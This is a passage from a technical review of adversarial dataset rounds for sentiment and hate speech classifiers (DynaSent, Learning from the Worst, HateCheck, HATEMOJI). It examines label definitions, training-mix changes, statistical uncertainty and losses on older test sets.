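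DynaSent's workers had separate labels for these cases. The instructions, printed in the paper's preprint (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020), reserve "no sentiment" for sentences that convey nothing about the author's positive or negative feelings, such as "The book is 972 pages long." These sentences became DynaSent's neutral class. The "mixed sentiment" label covered sentences with both good and bad, neither clearly outweighing the other.

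The instructions give "The waiting room is drab but the examination rooms are cheery enough" as an example of mixed sentiment. If a customer posted this sentence as a three-star review, the older test sets would label it neutral. Training on round 1 pushes Model 1 towards a different answer, because Potts and colleagues turned each worker's "mixed" response into one positive and one negative copy of the sentence, and never into a neutral one. A model that learns this pattern will label the review positive or negative and be marked wrong on the older test, although its ability to interpret the sentence hasn't declined.

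To measure the mismatch, Potts and colleagues had their workers relabel the SST-3 development set.

| Old SST-3 label | Now positive | Now negative | Now neutral | Now mixed | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 367 | 5 | 23 | 34 | 15 |
| Negative | 2 | 359 | 8 | 35 | 24 |
| Neutral | 64 | 57 | 44 | 39 | 25 |

The workers confirmed 83% of the positive labels and 84% of the negative ones, but only 44 of the 229 neutral labels (19%). Potts and colleagues emphasise the 28% of neutral sentences that turned out to be mixed or to have no majority. But mixed feelings are only part of the mismatch, because a larger share, 53%, came out as simply positive or negative. For instance, all five workers called "Barely gets off the ground" negative, although its SST-3 label is neutral.

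The table also gives a rough ceiling on the old neutral score for a model that has fully mastered the new definitions. Suppose such a model matches every new positive, negative and neutral label, and happens to guess the SST-3 label for every sentence that is mixed or has no majority. It would call 139 sentences neutral (23 + 8 + 44 + 39 + 25), and 108 of these would be neutral in SST-3. That gives

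precision = 108/139 = 0.78

recall = 108/229 = 0.47

F1 = 2 × 0.78 × 0.47 / (0.78 + 0.47) = 0.59

Without lucky guesses on the old neutral sentences, the score would be at most 0.29. Model 0 scored 45.4% on these sentences and Model 1 scored 40.0%. On round 1's neutral sentences, where the definition of neutral matches its newest training data, Model 1 scored 83.5%. Low neutral scores on SST-3 are therefore weak evidence that a model reads sentiment badly.

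### The training mix changed too

The mismatch explains both models' low neutral scores better than it explains the drops on Yelp and Amazon, which were largest for positive and negative reviews. If Model 1 had only moved three-star reviews out of the neutral class, its neutral score on Amazon would have fallen sharply, but it rose. Most of the drop must come from positive and negative reviews that Model 1 mislabelled.

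A likely cause is the change in the rest of the training data. Potts and colleagues cut the Yelp data from 650,000 reviews to 90,000 and the Amazon data from 3 million to 400,000 so that they would not dominate. They also upsampled two small datasets to give them more weight, repeating SST-3 three times and round 1 twice.

| Dataset | Share of Model 0's training data | Share of Model 1's training data | Change in macro F1 |
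|---|---|---|---|
| SST-3 | 4% | 24% | +0.5 |
| Yelp | 17% | 4% | −6.6 |
| Amazon | 78% | 20% | −4.1 |

Scores fell on the two datasets whose share shrank and held on the one whose share grew. Potts and colleagues also removed two-star and four-star Yelp and Amazon reviews from training because they considered many of them ambiguous, but the test sets still contain such reviews. Model 1 may well have trouble telling four-star reviews from three-star ones, since its training data included three-star and five-star reviews but none in between. Text length could also matter, since the round 1 items and SST-3 test items are single sentences, while the Yelp and Amazon items are whole reviews.

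A model trained on the reduced mix without round 1 would show how much of the decline came from the new data, but the paper does not include such a model. Its explanation that shifting labels caused the decline is plausible for the neutral class but unproven for the other two.

A second experiment gives the label explanation more support. Potts and colleagues trained Model 0 further on increasingly large random samples of round 1, without older data. As the samples grew, the neutral score on round 1 rose steadily, while the neutral scores on all three older development sets fell drastically. Positive and negative scores stayed high and slipped only slightly. General forgetting should have damaged all three classes, so a drop concentrated in neutral suggests that the datasets define neutral differently. The result isn't conclusive, because about 56% of the usable round 1 training sentences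 are neutral, and a model trained only on round 1 may start to overuse that label.

Further training of this kind also produced worse models overall, so Potts and colleagues trained Model 1 afresh on old and new data together. In *Emotions are Subtle*, Mohanty, Goyal and Dotterweich (2021) trained models on DynaSent's two rounds alone, and their results show the benefit of keeping the old data. Their basic RoBERTa model scored 81.0% on round 1, about the same as Model 1, but only 62.0% on SST-3, 56.5% on Yelp and 52.1% on Amazon. Accuracy fell most on neutral items. The Yelp figure is too low to compare directly, because Mohanty and colleagues cut each text to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and raising the limit to 256 added about six points of accuracy. SST-3 sentences are short, so the gap of nearly 11 points from Model 1 on that test is a better guide to how much accuracy is lost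 by leaving out the older data.

### Later models nearly solved the rounds but not SST-3

Potts and colleagues planned to start another round once models reached the human estimates. Their best attempt at a Model 2 used ELECTRA, another pretrained language model, and was still well short of those estimates on round 2. They say it still performed well on the older sets but give no figures. Beno (2025), in *ELECTRA and GPT-4o*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, both as released and after training on a mixture of the two rounds and SST-3.

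| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | SST-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 33.3 | 56.8 | 72.2 |
| Model 1 | 81.4 | 33.3 | 72.7 |
| Model 2 (ELECTRA) | 83.1 | 70.8 | not given |
| GPT-4o, as released | 81.0 | 80.1 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o, trained on the mixture | 90.6 | 89.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trained on the mixture | 89.7 | 87.0 | 75.8 |
| Human estimate | 88.0 | 90.0 | not given |

The trained GPT-4o has solved round 1 by Potts and colleagues' standard and is within a point of solving round 2. On SST-3, however, it is less than two points ahead of Model 0, a far smaller model from 2020, so anyone tracking progress with SST-3 alone would have seen almost none. Since such different models all score between 72% and 76% on SST-3, its labels probably limit scores more than the models' ability does.

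GPT-4o-mini's lead over GPT-4o on SST-3 fits this reading. GPT-4o did better on both DynaSent rounds, so it may have learned the new definitions more thoroughly, which would lower its SST-3 score. But the lead is only 1.8 points on 2,210 sentences, and Beno simply calls it surprising. About 92% of the training mixture came from DynaSent, which may also have lowered both models' SST-3 scores.

### Prompts as a way to stay close to natural text

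New rounds can also drift from older test sets in style. Potts and colleagues tried to limit this in round 2 by giving some workers a real Yelp sentence to edit, called the "prompt", while others wrote from scratch. In one example from the instructions, "The team did a great job" becomes "The host did a great job of making me feel unwanted", which is negative but uses positive words.

Workers used the prompts, and almost nobody copied one unchanged or ignored it completely. Their edits, measured by the number of characters changed, were mostly either slight adjustments or extensive rewrites. Compared with the unprompted sentences, the prompted ones had a much larger vocabulary and were longer, which brought them closer in length to the natural sentences of round 1. Longer texts tend to contain more different words, so Potts and colleagues controlled for length by repeatedly drawing 100 sentences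 from each group and five words from each sentence.

Workers without prompts tended to reuse tricks that had worked. Dozens of their sentences attribute an opinion to other people and then deny it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong." Such habits create new shortcuts, so Potts and colleagues switched entirely to prompts after the pilot. They kept the unprompted sentences for training only, flagged so that other researchers can remove them, and allowed at most one test sentence per prompt.

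The comparison is good evidence that prompts lead to more varied sentences. But some of the resemblance to round 1 is expected, because the prompts and the round 1 sentences both come from Yelp. Potts and colleagues also did not train one model on prompted sentences and another on unprompted ones, so they don't show that prompts prevent lower scores on fixed test sets. Prompts also can't fix a mismatch of definitions. For example, a natural sentence about a drab waiting room and cheery examination rooms still gets one label in DynaSent and another from a three-star rating.

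## Four rounds of hate speech data and the HateCheck test suite

The DynaSent models lost points on older review datasets partly because those datasets used "neutral" in a different sense. Hate speech datasets also disagree about labels, since some count any toxic comment and others count only attacks on particular groups. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) collected four adversarial rounds of hate speech data. For their outside check, they used HateCheck instead of an older dataset. HateCheck is a functional test suite, a set of short, simple cases grouped by the specific ability they test.

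### The four rounds

The starting model was a version of RoBERTa trained on 468,928 entries from 11 older datasets, and 22% of those entries were hateful or toxic. Between September 2020 and January 2021, 20 trained annotators wrote 41,255 new entries, 54% of them hateful. The project defined hate as abuse that targets a group characteristic such as religion or sexual orientation, so insulting one person for other reasons counted as non-hateful.

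| Round | Entries | Hateful | How annotators worked | Share that fooled the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,157 | 65% | Used their own creativity | 54.7% |
| 2 | 9,996 | 50% | Followed prompts about known weaknesses of such models | 34.3% |
| 3 | 9,950 | 50% | Took inspiration from real hateful content online | 27.8% |
| 4 | 10,152 | 50% | As in round 3, with one target group per annotator | 27.7% |

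From round 2 on, half of the entries were edited versions of other entries, changed just enough to flip the label. For example, an annotator could turn an attack on a minority into a non-hateful complaint by changing the target to the local council. Such pairs discourage a model from relying on single words.

Vidgen and colleagues think the falling error rate understates the models' improvement, because the annotators also became more skilled. But annotators made the label-flipping edits without seeing the model's answers, which may have made those entries less likely to fool it. As with Adversarial NLI, the conditions changed too much between rounds for the error rate to measure improvement precisely.

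The test sets include entries that the target model got right as well as those it got wrong, so the target does not automatically score near zero on its own round. During round 2, the team found that models did well on test entries by people who had also written training entries, but substantially worse on entries by others. They therefore took about half of each test set from one to four annotators whose work was in neither the training nor the development data.

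Annotators also agreed less on the labels in later rounds. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.82 for the original entries of round 2 but 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4. Subtle hostility, which people find harder to agree on, grew from 15% of hateful entries in round 2 to 29% in round 4. Lower model scores on the later rounds may therefore partly reflect disputed labels.

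### What cumulative training did

In the table below, M1 to M4 are the target models of rounds 1 to 4. Each was trained on all the data collected before its round, so M4 was not trained on round 4 data. The figures are macro F1 scores, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 11 older datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
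| M2 | + round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| M3 | + round 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
| M4 | + round 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Single round | Round 1 only | 92.2 | 62.9 | 47.7 | 52.4 |
| Single round | Round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |
| Single round | Round 3 only | 72.7 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 73.2 |
| Single round | Round 4 only | 72.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 69.6 |

A model trained only on round 1 scores 92.2 on that round but 47.7 on round 3, which is no better than guessing. One trained only on round 4 scores just 72.3 on round 1. M4, by contrast, scores 92.0 on round 1 and at least 75.9 on each of the others. Scores on round 1 rise slightly from M2 to M4, so there is no sign that adding new data hurt performance on the first round.

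Some of M4's advantage comes from upsampling. For each new target model, Vidgen and colleagues tried repeating the latest round's data different numbers of times, up to 100 or more, and kept the version that did best on the newest development set. They settled on 5 copies of round 1, 100 of round 2 and 1 of round 3. A model trained on the same data without repetition scored 0.8 to 2.0 points lower than M4 on the four test sets.

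M2 scores 3.2 points below M1 on the round 3 test set, even though it trained on the same data plus an extra round. On the development sets, M2 leads M1 by 8.3 points on round 3 and 7.7 on round 4. The main known difference between the development and test sets is that half of each test set comes from held-out annotators. M2 may have learned the habits of people who wrote for several rounds, which would help it less with entries from people it hadn't trained on. Each round has so few held-out annotators that the reversal could also be due to the style of one or two people.

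Oddly, the model trained only on round 2 also scores higher on the round 4 test set (74.9) than the model trained only on round 4 (69.6). Adding round 4 to a mixture of all the earlier data, without upsampling, moved the round 4 score from 73.9 to 72.9. That drop is within the variation between training runs, so about 8,000 new entries brought no measurable gain on entries from the same round.

### HateCheck and the loss behind the total

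Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* after reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Of its 29 tests, 18 contain different expressions of hate, such as threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings, and 11 contain harmless text that resembles hate, such as a statement that quotes an insult to condemn it. Most test cases come from templates in which only the name of the group changes, and the average case is nine words long. Five annotators checked each case, and at least four agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of cases. The team dropped the rest, along with every case built from the same templates.

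HateCheck accuracy rose from 60% for M1 to 95% for M4. Google's Perspective, the best of the four models that Röttger and colleagues had tested, reached 77%. M4 scored 95% on hateful cases and 93% on non-hateful ones.

Progress was less even along the way. M2 got 91% of the hateful cases right but only 67% of the non-hateful ones, which was worse than M1. Its total still went up, because 2,563 of the 3,728 cases are hateful and only 1,165 are not:

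total accuracy = 0.69 × accuracy on hateful cases + 0.31 × accuracy on non-hateful cases

For M2 this gives about 84%, roughly 24 points more than M1. With these weights, a model can lose two points on non-hateful cases for every point it gains on hateful ones and still improve its total. A model that called everything hateful would score 69%, nine points more than M1.

The composition of round 1 may explain M2's loss. Only 22% of the older data was hateful or toxic, but 65% of round 1 was hateful, and M2 trained on five copies of it. That could have made the model too likely to label text as hateful. The later rounds were evenly balanced and included many edits that flipped a text's label, which would correct this bias.

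The loss matters more in practice than its weight in HateCheck suggests. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) had people label 240,000 randomly chosen tweets from a single day, and on average 0.7% were hateful. At that rate, 10,000 tweets contain about 70 hateful ones, and a model that wrongly flags 1% of the others raises about 99 false alarms. Anyone using HateCheck to compare rounds should therefore look at the two accuracies separately.

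### How independent was the test?

HateCheck was a separate dataset, but Bertie Vidgen and Zeerak Waseem worked on both it and the rounds, and both projects drew on the same research into where hate speech models fail. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that their round 2 prompts for annotators exploit weaknesses similar to those HateCheck tests.

| Prompt in round 2 | Test in HateCheck |
|---|---|
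| Hateful terms with spaces between the letters | Hate with added spaces between characters |
| Rhetorical questions that make a hateful point | Hate phrased as a question |
| Replies that challenge hate, often by quoting it | Denouncements of hate that quote it |
| Statements that a group lacks some attribute | Negated hateful statements |
| Swearing in a non-hateful way | Non-hateful use of profanity |
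| Criticism of objects ("this cup is totally rubbish") | Abuse of objects ("I really can't stand cauliflower") |
| Insults to an individual | Abuse of individuals, not as members of a group |

Text shared between the two datasets is a minor problem. The team found no exact matches, but 21 when they ignored capitalisation and punctuation. If each match corresponds to one HateCheck case, memorising all of them would add at most 0.6 percentage points to a model's accuracy.

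A more serious concern is that the models were trained on the same kinds of case that HateCheck tests, especially since round 2 was upsampled. The 100 copies of its training entries made up about 60% of the training mix for M3 and M4. A high HateCheck score is therefore partly evidence that the models learned what their trainers set out to teach.

The order of the gains helps separate the two explanations. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) later ran all four models on HateCheck and found macro F1 scores of 62.4, 83.0, 92.1 and 94.9 for M1 to M4. Nearly two-thirds of the total rise came between M1 and M2, before annotators had received any prompts, so the prompts cannot explain most of the improvement. They could explain much of the recovery on non-hateful cases, from 67% for M2 to 93% for M4, since 12 of the 22 prompts asked for harmless text that a model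 might mistake for hate. But label-flipping edits started in the same round as the prompts, and no experiment separates their effects.

### Simple cases and ordinary posts

Even a fully independent HateCheck would support only a limited conclusion. Röttger and colleagues say it has "negative predictive power": failing a test reveals a weakness, but passing shows only that the model lacks that particular weakness. A model that correctly classifies "No [group] deserves to die" may still misread a long, sarcastic post. They recommend using the suite to supplement test sets of real hate speech, not replace them.

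HateDay gives an idea of how large the gap can be. Its main measure, average precision, is higher when a model ranks hateful posts above the others. Across models and languages, Tonneau and colleagues report an average of 87.2% on HateCheck and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of the difference arises because hateful posts are much more common in HateCheck. A model that ranked posts at random would get about 69% on HateCheck and under 1% on the tweets. The tweet score is still very low. M4 was one of five openly available models that they tested on English tweets, and the best of the five reached only 9.0%. The models commonly ranked merely offensive posts as highly as hateful ones.

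M4 does much better on machine-written text. In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 7,838 texts from six language models, and M4 came third with a macro F1 of 82.5. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated the comparison and again placed M4 among the top detectors, but found that detectors did far worse on text written by people. These differences matter because M4 remains popular. Its download page, Facebook's *LFTW R4 Target*, recorded about 1.2 million downloads in one month of 2026.

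### The missing scores on the older datasets

Scoring M1 to M4 on held-out parts of the 11 older datasets would be equivalent to the fixed-set checks for Adversarial NLI and DynaSent. Vidgen and colleagues report no such scores in the main text or appendices, so their paper does not show whether the new rounds reduced performance on the datasets used to train the first model.

There is some reason to suspect that performance on the older datasets fell. They supplied all of M1's training data and about 91% of M2's, but only about 36% of M3's and M4's, counting the copies of round 2. In DynaSent, scores fell on the two datasets whose share of the training mix shrank. The team also chose the number of copies using only results on the newest round, so the procedure did not guard against losses on older data. Because the older labels cover toxicity as well as hate, a model that learned the narrower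 definition would probably score lower on them even if it had become better at identifying hate. Later rounds with emoji started from these four rounds, so the gap matters for them too.

### Hatevolution: the same models on other fixed sets

Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested whether static hate speech benchmarks rank models the same way as tests that account for changes in language. Their tables also include scores for M1 to M4 on several outside datasets, which partly fill the gap.

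"Hatevolution: What Static Benchmarks Don't Tell Us" tests 20 models on four static benchmarks: HateCheck, the pooled test sets of the four rounds, HateXplain (social media posts) and the Implicit Hate Corpus (indirectly expressed hate). For comparison, it introduces two time-sensitive tests. The first uses 3,000 English Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and averages the macro F1 scores for each year. The second uses 341 pairs of sentences, in which the second sentence replaces one word of the first with a recent coinage of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling". A robust model should give both sentences the same label.

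The paper reports that the static rankings had a weak negative correlation with the Reddit ranking, between −0.28 and −0.15, and concludes that static benchmarks are unreliable guides to performance over time. Even taken at face value, these figures are weak evidence, because all of the 90% confidence intervals include zero. They also do not match the paper's own scores. Spearman's correlation for n models without ties is

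ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two tests. For HateCheck and the Reddit posts, the published scores of the 20 models give Σd² = 396, and therefore

ρ = 1 − (6 × 396) / (20 × 399) = 0.70

The paper reports a correlation of −0.27. The same calculation gives 0.70 for the pooled rounds, 0.75 for HateXplain and 0.66 for the Implicit Hate Corpus. Ranking models by macro F1 on the sentences with new words also gives positive correlations, from 0.57 to 0.68. Part of the agreement comes from weak models that did badly on every test, including two that gave usable answers to only 0.5% and 26% of HateCheck's cases. Without those two, the correlation between HateCheck and the Reddit posts is still 0.62. The published scores therefore suggest that static and time-sensitive tests rank a broad range of models fairly similarly.

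Comparing rounds depends on whether the tests agree about four versions of one model, which their agreement across 20 very different models does not establish. The macro F1 scores for the four versions are below.

| Test set | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 62.4 | 83.0 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| Four rounds, pooled | 58.3 | 70.2 | 81.2 | 81.0 |
| HateXplain | 69.9 | 69.9 | 71.0 | 70.8 |
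| Implicit Hate Corpus | 61.5 | 63.8 | 61.8 | 64.9 |
| Reddit posts, 2017–2022 | 59.8 | 55.3 | 56.4 | 59.2 |
| Sentences with new words | 64.5 | 59.3 | 54.4 | 57.4 |

The first model had no adversarial training, although Di Bonaventura and colleagues describe it as having had less than the other three. Facebook's *LFTW R1 Target* identifies it as the target model for round 1, and that model was trained only on the older datasets. Its score on the pooled rounds is consistent with this, being close to the average of M1's four scores in the earlier table. The first column therefore shows performance before any adversarial data was added, and the others show performance afterwards.

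HateXplain and the Implicit Hate Corpus are the nearest substitutes for the missing check on standard data. M4 scores 0.9 points higher than M1 on the first and 3.5 points higher on the second. With about 2,000 items in each set, the first difference could easily be due to chance, but the second probably isn't. Neither result suggests that the rounds did harm. However, M1 wasn't trained on either dataset, so these results can't show whether the later models got worse on the 11 datasets it was trained on.

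On the Reddit posts, M2 scores 4.5 points below M1. M4 scores 0.6 below M1, a gap too small to distinguish from chance with 3,000 posts. Most of M2's loss is again on non-hateful text, where its F1 averages 74.7 over the six years, compared with 80.7 for M1 and 78.5 for M4. This matches M2's drop on HateCheck's non-hateful cases, even though the Reddit posts come from real users and have no connection with the round 2 prompts.

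Adversarial training looks worse on new words. M1 changed its label on 3.5% of the pairs and M4 on 6.5%, but the difference is only about ten pairs. The macro F1 scores are even less certain. One model that called every sentence non-hateful scored 48.4, which implies that only about 6% of the sentences, or roughly 20 pairs, are hateful. Half of each score depends on those sentences, so a few different answers could account for M4's seven-point deficit.

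Di Bonaventura and colleagues conclude that dynamic adversarial training does not help models cope with changing language. The Reddit scores support this, though they don't show lasting harm. Between M1 and M4, the training raised HateCheck scores by more than 30 points but produced no measurable gain on ordinary posts.

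## Emoji rounds in hate speech detection and the effect on text-only scores

Several things changed at once in the four text rounds, including the annotators' instructions and the balance of labels. In *HATEMOJI*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) made a narrower change. They took a model trained on all four text rounds, collected three more rounds in which every entry contained an emoji, and scored each retrained model on the old text test sets. This is close to a direct test of how learning one new category of adversarial example affects a model's existing scores.

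### Three rounds with emoji

Writers can use emoji to express hate by replacing a group's name with a picture, replacing a violent verb with a knife, or putting an angry face after an otherwise neutral sentence. The training data for the starting model, a version of the pretrained language model DeBERTa, contained few emoji.

Ten trained annotators completed one round a week in May and June 2021. Two other annotators checked each label, and an expert settled disagreements. As in the later text rounds, annotators edited each entry to flip its label. The dataset, HatemojiBuild, has 5,912 entries, or about 2,000 per round. Half of the entries are hateful. Kirk and colleagues set aside a tenth of each round for testing, which gave 593 emoji test entries.

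The model error rate rose from 27.7% in the last text round to over 60% in the first emoji round. It fell by 24 points after one retraining, but by only one more point in the final round, to about 38%. A change in the annotators' tactics may have hidden further improvement in the models. In the first emoji round, annotators mostly replaced group names and letters in slurs with emoji. By the third, they had moved to irony and mockery, and the share of entries with implicit abuse had risen from 3.7% to 14.1%.

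### Text scores before and after

In the table below, E0 is the starting model, and E1, E2 and E3 are the models trained on one, two and three emoji rounds. F1 is for the hateful class.

| Model | Emoji F1 (593 items) | Emoji accuracy | Text F1 (4,119 items) | Text accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | 0.490 | 0.585 | 0.847 | 0.828 |
| E1 | 0.769 | 0.757 | 0.837 | 0.823 |
| E2 | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.842 | 0.824 |
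| E3 | 0.755 | 0.744 | 0.844 | 0.827 |

One round raised emoji F1 from 0.49 to 0.77, and the next two added nothing measurable. The 17-point accuracy gain is more than six standard errors, so it isn't due to chance. But it is somewhat inflated, because about a third of the emoji test entries come from the round in which annotators tried to fool E0.

On the text rounds, all three retrained models score slightly below E0. Kirk and colleagues say this suggests "no trade-off" for text-only hate speech. An accuracy of 0.828 on 4,119 items has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the error for F1 is similar here. If two models were scored on separate samples, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. E1 has the largest drop in accuracy, 0.5 points, and E3 drops by 0.1, both well within that error. E1's F1 drops by one point, which is still only about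 1.2 standard errors.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter test to claims of no change. Researchers decide in advance how large a change counts as negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. The 95% interval for the change in text accuracy runs from −2.1 to +1.1 points for E1 and from −1.7 to +1.5 for E3. E3 would pass with a limit of two points, E1 would narrowly miss it, and neither would pass with a limit of one point. A paired comparison would probably narrow these intervals.

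The intervals also leave out variation between training runs. Kirk and colleagues trained each model only once. In the text rounds, scores from repeated runs of the same target model had standard deviations of about 0.4 to 1.6 points on each round's test set. Another team had trained E0, so some of the change between E0 and E1 may come from differences in the training procedure. Training a model on the text data alone, using E1's procedure, would have separated the effect of those differences from the effect of the emoji data.

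### A steady total can hide offsetting changes

E1's F1 fell twice as far as its accuracy, which is a clue that its errors changed in kind. F1 depends on the number of hateful entries that the model correctly identifies (TP) and on its total number of errors:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + errors), so TP = errors × F1 / (2 × (1 − F1))

E0 made about 708 errors on the text sets and E1 about 729. The formula then gives

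E0: TP = 708 × 0.847 / (2 × 0.153) ≈ 1,960

E1: TP = 729 × 0.837 / (2 × 0.163) ≈ 1,872

E1 therefore caught about 88 fewer hateful entries than E0 but also raised about 67 fewer false alarms, so its accuracy hardly changed. Because the published scores are rounded, the figure of 88 could be off by about 25 either way. If 54% of the test entries are hateful, as in the text rounds overall, the share of hateful entries caught fell from about 88% to 84%, a drop too large to be explained by the selection of test items. By E3 the shortfall was only about 30 entries, which could be due to chance.

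*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) reports that "negative flips", items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, are common in text classifiers even after very slight changes in training. By the estimate above, the change from E0 to E1 must have produced at least 88 negative flips, although the net loss was only about 21 items. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips in updates with smaller overall gains. A nearly unchanged score therefore does not show that the individual answers stayed the same.

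The "no trade-off" claim holds for overall text accuracy to within about two points, but E1 missed more hateful text than E0 did.

### Smaller losses in HatemojiCheck

Before collecting the emoji rounds, Kirk and colleagues built HatemojiCheck, a functional test suite with 3,930 short cases. It has 2,126 original hateful cases in seven groups, such as threats in which an emoji replaces the verb. The other 1,804 are edited versions of three kinds. Identity edits replace the protected group with something else, such as pizza, so the sentence is no longer hateful. Polarity edits turn the sentiment positive. The third kind removes the emoji or replaces it with words.

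| Kind of case | Cases | E0 | E1 | E2 | E3 | Net change, E0 to E3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, hateful | 2,126 | 0.717 | 0.887 | 0.850 | 0.877 | +340 cases |
| Polarity edits | 902 | 0.778 | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.830 | +47 |
| Identity edits | 314 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.876 | −13 |
| Without emoji | 588 | 0.934 | 0.925 | 0.925 | 0.910 | −14 |
| All | 3,930 | 0.779 | 0.879 | 0.867 | 0.871 | about +360 |

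The total score rose by nine points, although scores fell on two of the four kinds of case. Kirk and colleagues also report that the gap between accuracy on the original cases and on those without emoji shrank from 21.7 points to 3.3. Lower accuracy on the cases without emoji accounted for 2.4 points of that reduction, so a smaller gap does not always reflect better performance.

The scores for individual tests show where the losses occurred. The counts below are worked out from rounded accuracies.

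| Test | Cases | Correct, E0 | Correct, E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity edit: threat with a verb emoji | 50 | 50 | 43 |
| Identity edit: emoji in place of letters | 45 | 30 | 22 |
| Identity edit: two words replaced by emoji | 46 | 46 | 42 |
| Identity edit: target shown as an emoji | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| Without emoji: neutral sentence about a group | 60 | 29 | 22 |
| Without emoji: hateful sentence that had a positive emoji | 88 | 87 | 82 |
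| Without emoji: hateful sentence that had a group emoji | 120 | 118 | 114 |
| Without emoji: threat in words | 60 | 57 | 59 |

Half of the net loss on cases without emoji comes from neutral sentences such as "My new manager is [group]". E0 wrongly labelled just over half of these sentences hateful, and E3 nearly two-thirds. A possible cause is that every entry in HatemojiBuild contains an emoji. The new data included sentences that an angry face made hateful, but not the same sentences without the emoji, labelled as not hateful.

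These cases are not inherently difficult. Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) tested GPT-3.5 on the same suite in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, and it got 96.7% of the neutral sentences right. On threats against unprotected targets, such as bigots, it got only 40% right, compared with 86% for E3. The two models' F1 scores for the hateful class were close, at 0.886 and 0.904, so the totals are a poor guide to which sentences each model gets wrong.

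The row that improved most also contains the largest loss in number of cases. E0 correctly classified essentially all of the 440 hateful sentences followed by a positive emoji, and E3 correctly classified about 392. These sentences were easy for E0 because the text was hateful by itself and the emoji had little effect on its predictions. All three retrained models did worse on this test, which makes the loss more credible than if it had appeared only in E3.

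### How uncertain are the small losses?

The same calculation as for the text scores gives a drop of 2.4 ± 3.1 points on cases without emoji and 4.1 ± 4.8 points on identity edits. Neither drop is clearly different from zero.

Pairing could change that. The table of individual tests implies at least 19 negative flips and six improvements among the identity edits. McNemar's test would then give

χ² = (19 − 6)² / (19 + 6) = 6.8

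which is above the 3.84 needed for significance. But if the models disagreed on 44 cases or more, with the same net loss of 13, the result would no longer be significant. For the cases without emoji, the loss of 14 would stop being significant at 52 disagreements.

Both calculations treat the cases as independent, and they are not. Kirk and colleagues built HatemojiCheck from templates, so the 60 neutral sentences are ten sentences with six group names inserted into each. A model that misreads one version will often misread the others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends clustered standard errors for such tests:

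SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where s̄ is the average score and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items i and j from the same template. When items from one template tend to be right or wrong together, the sum is positive and the standard error grows. In the extreme case where all six versions always get the same result, the 60 sentences provide only as much information as ten. The standard error of E0's score on them would then rise from about 6 points to 16. On one reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one.

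The losses on identity edits and on text without emoji are therefore a cause for concern but not yet established effects. Testing them properly would require more templates and several training runs, and adding more group names to the same ten sentences would help much less.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) shows that such losses can be real even when overall scores are very high. Wang and Song ran four current language models on HateCheck, the text suite that HatemojiCheck builds on. Each scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hateful and non-hateful cases. They then used the 421 templates that exist for all seven groups in HateCheck to compare each model's errors on one group with its errors on the other six in the same sentences. Two models missed hateful statements about women more often than those about the other groups, by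 8.3 and 4.4 points. Both gaps stayed above zero within their margins of error, which Wang and Song calculated by resampling whole templates.

### Half the weight on old rounds

Kirk and colleagues had a rule for balancing old skills against new ones. For each retrained model they compared eight candidates, from two model types and four levels of upsampling for the newest data (1, 5, 10 or 100 copies). They chose the candidate with the highest

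score = 0.5 × accuracy on all earlier rounds + 0.5 × accuracy on the current round

This weighting is a version of the discount for older rounds that Kiela and colleagues proposed. It gives each new item far more weight than each old one. When Kirk and colleagues chose E1, about 4,100 text items made up half of the score and 200 emoji items made up the other half, so one emoji item counted as much as about 20 text items.

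The rule discourages forgetting but doesn't prevent it. A candidate that gains ten points on the new round can lose up to ten on the old ones and still score higher under the rule. Kirk and colleagues also applied the rule to the test sets, so the published scores are probably slightly too high. The best of eight candidates probably benefited somewhat from chance on the 200 new items, where an accuracy near 76% has a standard error of 3 points.

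The table below shows how the weights affect the ranking of these models. It compares the equally weighted average of text and emoji accuracy with the published accuracy on all 4,712 items pooled. Kirk and colleagues used a slightly different rule from the equal average, because after the first emoji round they counted earlier emoji rounds among the old data.

| Model | Text | Emoji | Equal average | Pooled, as published |
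|---|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | 0.828 | 0.585 | 0.7065 | 0.786 |
| E1 | 0.823 | 0.757 | 0.7900 | 0.813 |
| E2 | 0.824 | 0.759 | 0.7915 | 0.813 |
| E3 | 0.827 | 0.744 | 0.7855 | 0.814 |

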